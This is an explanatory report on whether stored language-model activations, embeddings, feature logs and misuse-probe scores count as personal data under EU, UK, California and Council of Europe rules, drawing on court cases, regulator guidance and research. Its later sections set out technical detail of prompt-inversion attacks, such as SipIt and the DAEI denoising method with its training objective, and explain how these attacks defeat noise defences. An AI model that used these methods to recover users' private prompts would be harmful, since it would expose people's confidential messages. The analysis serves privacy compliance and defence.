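In November 2025, while the EDPB was preparing its guidelines, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a possible later recipient could identify them.

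The first part of the proposal largely restates the relative approach, but the second goes further. If a company without the key to a coded file sells the file to a data broker who has the key, the file is personal data for both of them under *Scania* and *EDPS v SRB*. Under the proposal, it would be personal data for the broker, but the seller could argue that the GDPR didn't apply to its side of the sale.

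The Commission also wanted the power to set criteria for when pseudonymised data stops being personal data for certain organisations. It would have done so through implementing acts, which are detailed rules the Commission adopts under an existing law.

Supporters of the change argue that the current definition is too uncertain and too broad. *EU's draft digital rules on personal data create uncertainty, lawmaker says* (Newman, 2026) reports that business groups expected the change to make it easier to keep data anonymous. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a privacy think tank, wants the relative approach written into Article 4(1). Its *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) argues that an overly broad definition doesn't protect people better, because companies spend limited compliance budgets on data that poses little risk.

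The main objection came from the regulators EDPB and EDPS (2026), who urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject the new definition, arguing that it departed from the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. In their joint opinion, as summarised by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they also argued that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They opposed the implementing acts as well, because deciding what is no longer personal data means deciding where the GDPR applies.

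The regulators' point about case law is strongest for the rule on later recipients, which would reverse part of *Scania*. It is weaker for the rest of the definition because the Court had already accepted that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. A company that only wanted this principle confirmed could rely on *EDPS v SRB* without a change to the GDPR.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, sided with the regulators. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*, its first compromise text, from 20 February 2026, deleted both the new definition and the article on pseudonymisation. In comments published in the Council's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France welcomed keeping the existing definition as the Court had recently interpreted it. Poland also supported the deletion, but remained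 open to addressing the issue without changing the definition.

Business federations from eleven countries, including Ireland, Spain and Poland, protested in a letter to the EU institutions that dropping the two provisions would undermine some of the package's most important goals for simplifying the law (D9+ business federations, 2026). European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil-rights groups, welcomed the deletions in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

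The member states agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Trilogues, the talks in which the Council, the Parliament and the Commission settle the final text, can begin only after the Parliament has agreed its own position.

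The European Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lead lawmakers, said in March that the Commission's definition would create more legal uncertainty. By June, a draft report would have deleted several of the proposed measures to ease GDPR compliance, according to *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (Tar, 2026). The lawmakers presented a first draft in July and planned to negotiate amendments after the summer.

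In early December 2026, the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament had paused those negotiations because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided. The existing definition remains in force unless the Parliament and the Council agree to change it.

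## Are stored activations, embeddings and feature logs personal data under that test?

Activations, embeddings, feature logs and monitor scores are almost certainly personal data for a company that stores them beside account numbers. For other holders, the answer depends on whether they have the original text, the model that produced the records, or a code that connects several records to one user. It also depends on who else is likely to receive the records.

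Most of this is inference from general rules, because neither the CJEU's leading cases nor the EDPB's draft guidelines deal with activations. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the consultation on the guidelines ran until 30 October 2026.

One view is that activations have the same status as the prompt itself. Another is that their status depends on what each holder could do with them, and a third is that they are abstract numbers that aren't about anyone.

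### The prompt in another form

Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise". They argue that anyone who stores or transmits activations is in effect handling the user's text and should have the same legal duties. They base this on the theorem that different prompts produce different activations and on SipIt's exact recovery of prompts.

EU law supports the view that information can be personal data whatever its format. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, point out that a JPEG, MP3 or PDF file can be personal data even though nobody can read its contents without software. Reading a file of activations also requires software, namely the model.

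However, if activations get the same protection as the prompt, they get none when the prompt isn't personal data. The theorem also concerns what is recoverable in principle, while whether data is personal under the GDPR depends on what a particular holder could realistically do. SipIt needs the model's weights and the activation at every token, and many holders lack one or the other.

The argument also doesn't cover records that contain little text, such as a misuse score beside an account number. Recovering text is one way to show that a record is personal data, but it is often unnecessary.

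### What the holder can do

The relative view is closest to the CJEU's recent case law. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), an article from the Swiss law firm VISCHER, applied this view to language models a year before the judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. It argues that data-protection duties fall on people and organisations, so it makes little sense to ask whether a model is personal data without saying who holds it.

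The article compares a model to a locked vault full of personal data. People who can reach the vault but have no key have no data-protection duties, except perhaps a duty not to give the vault to someone with a key. The key to a model is a prompt that makes it produce the information, and the key to a stored activation is the model that computed it. Someone who recovers the lithium question from an activation would still need something like the table of accounts to find out who wrote it.

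VISCHER and the EDPB disagree about how much a holder's interest in identifying people should count. VISCHER gives the example of an identifying document in a large, disorganised pile. The owner will search the pile only if they care enough about the result, so an owner with no interest doesn't reasonably have the means to identify anyone. The EDPB cautions against this kind of argument. A company that says its researchers don't care who wrote the prompts would have a better case under VISCHER's reading than under the EDPB's draft guidelines.

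VISCHER also says identification takes more than singling someone out, but under the EDPB's draft, a code that lets a company recognise a user and treat them differently is enough. This difference matters for activation logs that have a random user code in place of a name.

After *EDPS v SRB*, Lewis Silkin (2025) suggested that companies training AI on other organisations' data could in some cases argue that the GDPR doesn't apply, if they can't identify anyone. A laboratory that received coded activations could make the same argument, but would have to reconsider if it later obtained the model or a list of users.

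### The Hamburg paper on model weights

The best argument for the third view comes from HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a 2024 discussion paper from Hamburg's data-protection authority. It concerns a model's weights, so using it for activations requires an analogy. The paper makes three claims:

- Storing a language model isn't processing of personal data, because the model contains none.
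- People therefore have no right to access, correct or delete data in the model itself, although they can have these rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs.
- Training on personal data must comply with the GDPR, but a violation during training doesn't make it unlawful to use the finished model.

HmbBfDI illustrates the first claim with the name "Mia Müller". A tokenizer splits it into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns in training that "ller" often follows "Mü" in certain contexts. This is a fact about language, and the model has no entry for Mia Müller. By contrast, an exam script or a vehicle identification number exists to point to a particular person or their property. HmbBfDI concludes that weights don't relate to anyone, so a holder's means of identifying people don't matter. The Danish authority reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical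 report.

Researchers had already extracted training text, including personal details, from models. HmbBfDI doubts that this changes the answer. The attacks take expertise and time, an attacker needs the original training data to check that the output is real, and German law may prohibit some attacks.

### The replies

The main reply was the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued that December at the Irish authority's request. It rejects a general rule that models are anonymous, because information from the training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and someone may be able to extract it.

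According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the probability of extracting any of that data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the probability of obtaining it by querying the model, even by accident. National authorities have to assess this case by case, taking account of all means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB also says that models designed to provide personal data from their training, such as a model tuned to imitate an individual's voice, can't be anonymous.

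VISCHER also disagrees with Hamburg, on technical grounds. It argues that Hamburg's paper looks at single tokens, although a model stores facts across its whole network. GPT-4o could give Donald Trump's date of birth because the date and the name appeared together so often in its training data.

The same article shows that models don't store all the information they output about people. When asked for the birthday of the privacy activist Max Schrems, GPT-4o gave 9, 14 and 3 October 1987 at three randomness settings. VISCHER infers that the model had stored the month and year but not the day. When the question used the name "Maximilian Schrems", the model usually answered 11 October, so a small change in wording may affect what someone can get out of a model.

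Nolte and colleagues argue more broadly that models can themselves be personal data, and make four points against the Hamburg and Danish view:

- The format of the information is irrelevant.
- Unlike a statistical report, a model can answer a question about a named person.
- Partly wrong information can still identify someone.
- Facts about people are stored in the weights, because researchers can edit them there.

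To demonstrate the last point, they edited the open model GPT-J to complete a sentence about the US president's surname with "Macron" instead of "Trump". The edited model still answered "Trump" when they reworded the prompt. The experiment supports their claim that the weights hold such facts, but it also shows that deleting one is hard.

The EDPB's opinion says only that models trained on personal data will very likely need a thorough assessment, so Nolte and colleagues go too far in reading it as implying that most such models are personal data. Hamburg's general claim is still hard to defend, since a single memorised address or birthday is a counterexample. Its more modest point, that most training text leaves no recoverable trace, is better supported. Nolte and colleagues themselves cite estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word.

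### Why activations differ from weights

Even if Hamburg is right about weights, its reasons mostly don't apply to activations. A model's weights combine the effects of a huge number of texts, and removing one web page from the training data would usually change them very little. VISCHER notes that GPT-3 is 350 gigabytes but was trained on about 45 terabytes of text, roughly 128 times as much, so most of the detail had to be lost.

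An activation comes from one prompt. The full set of activations for the lithium question takes up far more space than the sentence itself, and inversion attacks can recover the words from them. The EDPB compares a dataset with and without one person's data, and without the writer's message these activations would not exist.

Hamburg's argument about targeted links supports the same conclusion. The operator computed the activations to answer this message and stored them as a record of it. They are more like Nowak's exam answers than like statistics about which syllables follow "Mü".

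HmbBfDI also explains in a footnote that weights differ from encrypted text because no key restores a model's training data, whereas the right key restores an encrypted text completely. A full set of activations is more like encrypted text, because anyone with the model that produced them can use it much like a key to recover the prompt.

Recovering a prompt is also easier in practice than extracting text from weights, because the result can be checked with the model alone, without the training data. Hamburg's concern about illegal attacks also applies less to an operator that analyses its own records with its own model, since it doesn't have to break into anything.

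Nikolaou and colleagues point out that the Hamburg paper concerns training data in weights rather than representations computed from a user's prompt. The paper doesn't claim to cover those representations, and HmbBfDI accepts that people can have rights over what they type in. The paper's use of the word "embeddings" may cause confusion, because it refers to relationships between tokens that a model learns in training. A company therefore can't rely on the paper to argue that a database of embedded customer messages contains no personal data.

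Guidance from Germany's federal and state authorities supports the opposite conclusion. DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) covers systems that search a vector database for relevant passages and add them to the prompt. It says that a company needs a legal basis to embed personal data from its documents and store the result, and that people have rights of access, correction and deletion over any personal data in the vector database.

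DSK takes this position even though it says nobody can determine exactly what an embedding means. But in the databases it describes, each vector is stored with its passage or a link to that passage, so the guidance doesn't settle whether a vector on its own is personal data.

The comparison with weights works better for the tools that read activations. An SAE or a probe may be trained on messages from thousands or millions of people. If so, the EDPB's test for trained models should apply to it. A feature log is different because the SAE computed it from one message. A company's SAE could therefore be anonymous while its feature logs are personal data.

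### Five holders

The next table applies the test to a file of records from many users' messages, including the lithium question. If a few people in the file are identifiable, the GDPR usually covers the whole file. The words in brackets show how much confidence the existing rules justify.

| Holder | Activations or key-value caches | Embeddings | Feature logs | Probe scores | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
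| Model provider with account logs | Yes (high) | Yes (high) | Yes (high) | Yes (high) | Account numbers identify the writers |
| Business customer with a vector database | Yes, if it has them (high) | Yes (high) | Yes, if it has them (high) | Yes, if it has them (high) | Customer IDs or stored messages identify the writers |
| Cloud host acting as processor | Yes (medium) | Yes (medium) | Yes (medium) | Yes (medium) | Its customer can identify the writers |
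| Independent safety auditor with the model but no names | Probably (medium) | Probably (medium) | Probably (low) | Probably not, unless it reports individual records (low) | Some of the messages name people |
| Researcher with a published dataset | Probably (medium) | Probably (medium) | Unclear (low) | Probably not (medium) | Anyone can search the data, and some source texts name people |

The model provider can identify people by account number, without an inversion attack. Even a low misuse score relates to the account holder, because its purpose is to help decide how to treat them. Deleting the account numbers from the vectors would not prevent identification if the provider kept the chats elsewhere, because it could still match the vectors to the chats.

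**The business customer** might be a pharmacy that answers questions through a chatbot and stores each question's embedding with a customer ID. If it deleted the IDs and the text from that database but kept the questions in its support system, it could match the embeddings to the questions in the same way. A database of product manuals would mostly fall outside the GDPR, apart from any names in them.

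**The cloud host** stores the records for one of these companies and may be unable to read them. The EDPB would still judge whether they are personal data from the customer's perspective, partly because the GDPR places some duties directly on processors. Confidence is medium because this reasoning comes from a draft, and the CJEU left Deloitte's position open in *EDPS v SRB*. If the host used the records for its own purposes, such as developing a better way to compress caches, the host's ability to identify people would count for that use.

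**The safety auditor** is in the same position as the cloud host if it only follows the provider's instructions. If it decides for itself why and how to analyse the vectors, its own means of identifying people matter. With the model, it could recover the lithium question but wouldn't know who had asked it, so those activations alone would probably be anonymous for the auditor. In a file of thousands of chats, however, some will contain a signed email, a CV or a home address, which could identify someone.

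The EDPB accepts a contract that forbids the auditor to identify anyone only as an addition to technical measures. It doesn't treat such a ban as a legal prohibition, since the parties can change or ignore it. The auditor's lack of expertise might not help the provider either. In one of the EDPB's examples, a business partner can't carry out a re-identification technique but could easily hire someone who can, so the technique still counts.

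The auditor's reports can also make the data personal. If the auditor tells the provider that record 4,512 looks like a request for help with a cyberattack, the provider can look up the account and restrict it. Under the EDPB's rule on transfers, the record would be personal data for that report and indirectly for the auditor, even if it were only a single score. An auditor that reported only totals, such as how many messages a probe had misclassified, would largely avoid this.

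A researcher might download activations that a company computed from real chats with an open model and then published. Because anyone can get the file, an assessment has to cover what journalists, employers and acquaintances could do with it. The research institute in the EDPB's example of a diagnosis table could leave patients' friends out of its assessment because the table was not public, but a company that publishes activations can't do the same. Someone who recognised a friend's unusual question could recover the rest of the conversation and learn things the friend had never told them.

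Many research datasets come from public web pages. Nolte and colleagues note that personal data is still personal data after someone makes it public, so activations from a page about a named person can also be personal data. The case for treating activations as personal data is weaker if the publisher releases them singly and in random order, because SipIt needs the complete sequence. If the source texts are fiction about invented people, the activations should be anonymous.

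### Prompts with no name, or with someone else's

Most prompts don't contain a name, but that doesn't matter when the record has an account number. A log showing that an account holder asked for a lasagne recipe at 7 p.m. describes something that person did, so it relates to them by its content.

A single prompt with no name or account number will usually be anonymous. Prompts are less likely to be anonymous when a user code links many of them. The EDPB describes a company that removes all direct identifiers from an app's location data but keeps a 24-hour track for each user. If a user spends every night in one residential building and every working day in one commercial building, the track reveals their home and workplace. In the same way, a month of prompts with the same code could reveal someone's job, town and illnesses. Feature logs could reveal these things even if nobody recovered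 the text of the prompts.

A prompt can also be about someone other than the user. Suppose the user had asked, "Can my brother Emil Varga drink wine while he is taking lithium?" The activations would relate to Emil because they contain information about his health, and to the user because they record what the user asked. Emil would be a data subject if the holder could realistically identify him, even if he had no account and did not know the record existed.

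The activations contain information about Emil because the prompt did, so the debate over weights doesn't affect his case. VISCHER gives a similar example, in which a user asks a model for a love letter to Amelia Smith from Manchester. Her name appears in the letter because the user typed it, whether or not it was in the training data.

### Deleted texts and missing models

Deleting a prompt doesn't change the vectors computed from it, so they remain personal data if they are stored with an account number. Even without an account number, someone who has the model may be able to rebuild the text from the vectors and find a name in it.

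Deleting stored chats prevents the company from running them again to find one that matches a record. This helps most with records that contain little recoverable text, such as an unlabelled score or the embedding of a long document. To remove personal data from a search system, a company would have to delete both the document and its entry in the vector database. DSK says this is feasible because each entry can be found and deleted individually.

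A holder that has the vectors but not the model lacks the means to decode them. If there are also no names or user codes, the vectors are probably anonymous for that holder. This can change if the developer publishes the model or someone leaks it. According to the EDPB, anonymous data becomes personal data again once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, so holders should reassess that likelihood from time to time.

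The security of the key also matters. In another of the EDPB's examples, a media company plans to send a public authority data that identifies people only when combined with information on the company's own servers. The data is anonymous for the authority, which will obey the law, but not for criminals who might intercept it, because the company's security is out of date and hackers have already broken into its systems and those of other media companies. A provider that sent activations to a partner and kept the model on a poorly protected server would have the same problem.

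Destroying the model may not be enough either, because one of Dong and colleagues' attacks needs only examples of texts and their activations. A company that deleted a retired model but kept some old prompts with their activations could train such an attack on them, then use it to recover deleted prompts from the activations it still held.

### Averages over many users

An average over many users is the record most likely to be anonymous. An average of one user's messages, like the user embedding in OpenAI's guide, describes that user and is personal data for a company that knows whose it is.

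Averages over small or changing groups can also reveal individual vectors. Let mₙ be the average of n users' vectors, and mₙ₋₁ the average for the same group without one of them. Anyone with both averages can calculate the missing user's vector x:

x = n · mₙ − (n − 1) · mₙ₋₁

If a company published a new average each time a user joined, it would reveal every new user's vector, apart from rounding errors. The same calculation reveals the sixth engineer's salary in the EDPB's example.

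A single average may reveal whether someone belongs to the group it was computed from. The EDPB warns that revealing membership can by itself disclose information about a person, and gives the example of a supposedly anonymous dataset that shows Alex is a member of a rowing club. Membership would be far more sensitive if the average came from patients at a clinic for bipolar disorder.

To test for membership, someone could compute the vector for a message they knew the person had sent, and measure how closely it aligns with the average. If the n vectors in the average have d numbers each, equal lengths and independent random directions, the person's own contribution to the result is roughly √(d/n) times as large as the random variation from everyone else's vectors, so the test would work better when d is large relative to n.

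With 4,096 numbers and 100 users, the ratio is 6.4, so membership would be easy to detect. With a million users, it is 0.064, and the contribution would be indistinguishable from noise. Messages about similar subjects have similar vectors, so real activations are not independent and a company couldn't rely on these exact figures. It would have to test its own averages before treating them as anonymous.

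## How do California, the United Kingdom and other jurisdictions answer?

A feature log stored with account numbers would almost certainly be personal data in California and the United Kingdom, as it is in the EU. The jurisdictions differ more on records without account numbers and records computed from public web pages.

### California's AB 1008

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives the state's residents rights over their personal information, which it defines as information that identifies, relates to or describes a particular consumer or household, or that someone could reasonably link to one. The definition doesn't specify who has to be able to make the link.

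The amendment AB 1008 adds a list of formats in which personal information can exist. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024, and EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup* gives 1 January 2025 as its effective date. The list covers physical formats, such as paper and vinyl records; digital formats, such as text and audio files; and "abstract digital formats", including compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information".

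In June 2024, the last example in AB 1008 was "the model weights of artificial neural networks". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) records industry associations' objections that weights are mathematical values with no personal data in them, and that companies would struggle to answer access and deletion requests for them.

The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied that models can reproduce large parts of their training data, and compared the models to .zip files. A business could conceivably use a language model to compress people's details and send them to a buyer. Bauer-Kahan thought the CCPA should then apply just as if the business had sent a compressed spreadsheet. But she agreed to replace "model weights" with the current wording to make the provision clearer.

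CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, complained in a veto request that the bill, as reworded, didn't define "AI systems". Francis, Do and Gray, in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, point out that a system can include much more than a model, such as the user interface and the tools that monitor how people use the system.

Francis and colleagues also cite a legislative analysis from August 2024, which suggested that a company could comply with a deletion request by filtering its system's outputs. Because filtering leaves the model unchanged, they infer that the law doesn't necessarily treat models as containing personal information. They expected California's Attorney General and its privacy agency to settle the question, which is much the same as the one disputed in Europe over weights.

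### Does a stored vector fall within it?

A stored vector can't output anything by itself, so it isn't an AI system in any ordinary sense, but the law can still cover it. A memo from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) describes the formats as "including but not limited to" those on the list, so personal information can exist in an unlisted format. A listed format isn't enough to make data personal information. Encrypted files are on the list, for example, but an encrypted file of weather readings isn't about anyone.

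Some stored records resemble the listed examples. An embedding is a little like a compressed file that has lost some detail. When a key-value cache is loaded back into its model, the two form a system that can output the conversation, as Luo and colleagues showed with their injection attack. Bauer-Kahan's comparison with .zip files fits activations better than weights, because someone with the model can often recover a whole message from its activations.

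The main question is whether someone could reasonably link a record to a consumer or household. They could if the record is stored with an account number.

The CCPA's examples of personal information include inferences that a business draws from other data to profile, for example, a consumer's preferences, behaviour or psychological trends. In a 2022 opinion, California's Attorney General concluded that consumers can ask to see inferences a business generated internally, even if it drew them from public information. The business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, such as the algorithm it used.

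If a company used the "psychiatric medication" entry in the lithium log to choose adverts for the writer, the entry would be this kind of inference. A misuse score is a harder case because a company could argue that one number is not a profile. That argument wouldn't help much if the score were stored with an account number. The score would still be linked to a particular consumer, and inferences are only one example of personal information.

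The CCPA excludes deidentified information, which has to meet two requirements. First, nobody could reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer or otherwise link it to them. Second, the business that holds it must:

- take reasonable measures to prevent anyone from associating it with a consumer or household
- publicly commit to keeping it deidentified and not trying to reidentify it, except to test its own methods
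- require any recipients, by contract, to follow the same rules

Suppose a company removes the account numbers from a set of activations and sends them to a laboratory that has the model. The company makes the public commitment and the laboratory signs the contract. The activations could still fail the first requirement, because the laboratory could recover the prompts, some of which would contain names. The company could also match the activations to its stored chats.

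If the records were probe scores instead, they could meet the first requirement but fail the second because the company had never made the commitment. The company would then lose the exclusion, but it could still argue that the scores were not personal information because nobody could reasonably link them to a consumer. The EDPB's draft guidelines treat contracts as an addition to technical measures, so a careful company would need both contracts and technical measures in either jurisdiction.

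The CCPA also applies mostly to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data trading, two limits with no close equivalent in the GDPR. A university or charity that audits models would therefore usually have no direct duties under the CCPA.

The CCPA also excludes publicly available information. An early version of AB 1008 would have removed this exclusion for anything companies gathered from websites with automated tools. Industry groups objected that public information doesn't become private because of how someone collects it, and that the change would violate the First Amendment. Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop that part of the bill. The CCPA therefore probably doesn't cover most activations computed from ordinary public web pages, like those in Koriagin and colleagues' experiments.

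### The United Kingdom's motivated intruder

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's definition of personal data when it left the EU. Its courts don't have to follow recent CJEU judgments such as *EDPS v SRB*, but the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had already adopted the relative approach in its anonymisation guidance of March 2025. Under that guidance, information is anonymous if the risk of identification is "sufficiently remote".

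To judge that risk, the ICO recommends imagining a motivated intruder, someone who has no prior knowledge but wants to identify a person in the data. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more. The basic test doesn't assume hacking skills, specialist equipment or a willingness to commit crimes such as burglary. The intruder is therefore more capable than an average member of the public but less capable than a well-equipped expert.

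A company that published activations from an open model, computed from real chats, would find it hard to show that the risk of identification was remote. A competent person with a rented graphics processor could probably recover some of the prompts and search online for the names in them. Recovering prompts might have counted as specialist work a few years ago, but the methods are now public, anyone can download the model, and AI agents can write and run the code.

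The result could differ for a closed model, because an intruder without access to it would probably have to steal its weights, which goes beyond what the basic test assumes. The intruder would learn almost nothing from an unlabelled misuse score, whichever model it came from.

The ICO's test assumes that the intruder is motivated to identify someone, so a company can't pass it by saying that nobody would be interested. The EDPB is also cautious about such claims, but it lets a company weigh a record's value against the cost of re-identifying it. That comparison might help a company with a file of dull messages, but the ICO's test assumes that the intruder would try to read them anyway.

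The EDPB's draft is stricter in other respects, because the people it considers can include criminals and those who already know something about the data subject. The ICO's intruder starts with no such knowledge, so a company that used only the ICO's test could overlook a friend who recognises an unusual question in a published file.

The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 also makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the controller responsible for de-identifying it. The Act provides defences, including one for testing whether the de-identification works. The offence is a weak basis for calling a file anonymous. A company might argue that it makes identification unlikely, since *Breyer* excluded illegal means, but the offence only applies to data that is still personal. It would also do little to deter someone who downloaded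 the file in another country.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed several parts of British data-protection law but did not change the definition of personal data. An earlier bill from the previous government would have narrowed the definition, counting information as personal data only if the controller or processor could identify the person by reasonable means, or knew or should have known that a likely recipient could. The bill lapsed before the 2024 general election. The European Commission later made a similar proposal for the GDPR, but went further by disregarding whether a later recipient could identify the person.

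### The Council of Europe's draft guidelines

The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU, administers Convention 108, a data-protection treaty from 1981. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026), 34 countries had ratified the modernised version, Convention 108+, by June 2026. It needs 38 ratifications to enter into force. Under Convention 108+, a person isn't identifiable if identifying them would take unreasonable time, effort or resources, which is close to the GDPR's test.

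The treaty's committee is preparing guidelines on systems built around language models. The May version, the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), lists the data these systems process during use, including prompts, uploaded files, usage logs, telemetry (automatic measurements of how a system is running) and behavioural metadata. According to the draft, such data is often directly linked to identifiable users. The draft also covers datasets that companies derive from people's interactions with a system.

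The list doesn't mention activations, embeddings or feature logs. A feature log with account numbers would still fit easily under usage logs or derived datasets, but the draft offers little guidance on unlabelled vectors.

Two other points in the draft are relevant to feature logs and monitor scores. First, data that doesn't seem sensitive can reveal someone's health or political opinions when a company combines and analyses it, even if the company never meant to collect such information. Second, false statements a model generates about an identifiable person can be personal data. By the same reasoning, a score that wrongly suggests an account holder asked for help with a cyberattack can also be personal data.

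A newer version of the Council of Europe's draft privacy rules, from August, comes closer to addressing activations. PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026) quotes a passage about "intermediate operations", in which a system may process personal data even if neither the original input nor the final output contains any.

Claude's unprompted guess that a user was a native Russian speaker shows how this could happen. The passage means that a company can't rule out that an intermediate result is personal data by checking the prompt and the reply, not that every intermediate result is personal data.

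PPC Land reports that, under the August draft, organisations should also be able to find, correct and delete personal data in every layer of a system's memory, including caches and vector stores. Vector stores hold embeddings, so this supports the German authorities' position on vector databases. "Caches" is less clear because it could mean saved text, key-value caches or both.

The guidelines would explain the treaty without adding new obligations. The committee planned to discuss them again at its November 2026 meeting.

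In 2025 the committee endorsed an expert report by Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025), *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*. It describes a feature in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet that is active on text about Margaret Thatcher, including her age, her address in Downing Street and her role as prime minister. Barberá and Popa-Fabre suggest that developers might one day be able to change or disable the features associated with a particular person.

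Barberá and Popa-Fabre discuss such features as evidence of what a model learned in training. In a feature log, though, an active Thatcher feature would suggest that a particular user had written about her. If the feature stood for a living politician, the entry could be personal data about both the politician and the user.

### Where the same log gets different answers

The table applies the three sets of rules to four logs. The EU column relies partly on the EDPB's draft guidelines.

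| Log and holder | EU | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature log with account numbers, held by the model provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activations from private chats, without names or account numbers, held by a non-profit auditor that has the model | Probably, because some chats name people | Probably, for the same reason | The CCPA usually doesn't apply to the auditor |
| Activations from public web pages about named people, held by a large AI company that has the model | Probably | Probably | Probably not, because the source is public |
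| Probe scores without account numbers or dates, held by a company that can't match them to anyone and won't share them | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not, but the deidentified exclusion also requires a public commitment |

The third answer for California could change if the company used the activations to build profiles of the people named on the pages. Under the Attorney General's opinion, the inferences in those profiles could be personal information even though the pages were public.

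## Can noise, compression or encryption make stored activations anonymous?

Noise, compression and encryption don't make stored activations anonymous for a company that can still connect them to its users' accounts or chats. They can help against someone who obtains only the file, but many defences that researchers have tested either fail against newer attacks or make the vectors nearly useless. Deleting most of a record's information is more reliable than disguising it.

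The EDPB's draft guidelines require the risk of identification to be insignificant, though not necessarily zero, for everyone in a file. Studies of defences mostly report how much text an attack recovers on average. A low average doesn't show that a file meets this standard, because noise could protect 99 prompts and still let an attacker recover a name from the hundredth.

### How much noise SipIt can tolerate

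The simplest defence is to add a small random number to each entry of a vector before storing it. Nikolaou and colleagues prove how much error SipIt, their token-by-token attack, can always withstand. Take one position in the prompt, with the earlier tokens already known, and let Δ be the smallest distance between the activations that any two candidate tokens would produce there. If e is the error in the stored vector, SipIt is certain to find the right token as long as:

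‖e‖ < Δ/2

Within this limit, the stored vector is less than Δ/2 from the correct candidate and more than Δ/2 from every other, so only one candidate can match.

Suppose Δ is 0.129 at "lithium". This was the smallest distance between any two prompts in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, used here as a stand-in for the distance between candidate tokens. The error must then be shorter than half of Δ, or 0.0645. Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) with standard deviation σ in each of 4,096 entries has a total length of about σ√4,096, or 64σ. The guarantee therefore holds at σ = 0.0005, where the length is about 0.032, but not at σ = 0.01, where the length is about 0.64, or about ten times the limit.

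Recovery can still work beyond the limit if the attacker compares all the candidates and chooses the closest, instead of accepting the first match. A wrong token looks closer only if the noise moves the vector far enough towards that token's activation, and random noise is spread over 4,096 directions. With σ = 0.01, the noise typically moves the vector about 0.01 in any one direction, but a mistake requires more than 0.0645. Even if every wrong token were only 0.129 away, the chance of any mistake in the 12-token question would be less than 1 in 10,000.

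With σ = 0.1, the attacker would confuse two candidates this close together about a quarter of the time. Most candidates are probably further apart, and the later activations would help correct mistakes. An operator would therefore need far more noise than the theorem's limit suggests. These figures assume that the attacker has the exact model.

### Noise in stored embeddings

Morris and colleagues suggested adding Gaussian noise to embeddings to defend against their own attack, vec2text. Seputis and colleagues repeated the test on five text collections and found the best balance at σ = 0.01, where vec2text mostly failed but search still worked. They warn that the noise must be tuned carefully, because too much damages the search results.

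A newer attack, from *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), recovers much of the text at that setting. The paper also explains why vec2text fails. Vec2text compares the stored embedding with the embedding of a guess. If the encoder adds noise to every embedding it returns, the difference between the two contains noise from both. As the guess improves, noise makes up more of the difference, and vec2text starts to correct errors that aren't there.

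Their attack, DAEI, cleans both embeddings before comparing them. It trains a network h to remove noise without ever seeing a clean embedding, by minimising:

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

Here y is a noisy embedding with d entries, and div h(y) measures how strongly the network's output reacts to small changes in its input. The average of this formula equals the average squared distance between the network's output and the clean embedding, even though the clean embedding doesn't appear in it. A network that copied its input would score dσ², the average squared length of the noise. The attacker needs to know σ, but can estimate it to within about 1% by embedding the same text ten times.

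The table gives results for GTR-base embeddings of texts cut to 32 tokens. Results with noise use σ = 0.01. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences two texts share.

| Attack | Embeddings | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Clean | 63 | 87 |
| vec2text, trained on clean embeddings | Noisy | 13 | 50 |
| vec2text, trained on noisy embeddings | Noisy | 19 | 58 |
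| DAEI | Noisy | 49 | 77 |

DAEI did as well on a collection of medical questions it hadn't trained on, with a BLEU score of 49. Doubling the noise without retraining the attack lowered its score on the main collection only to 40.

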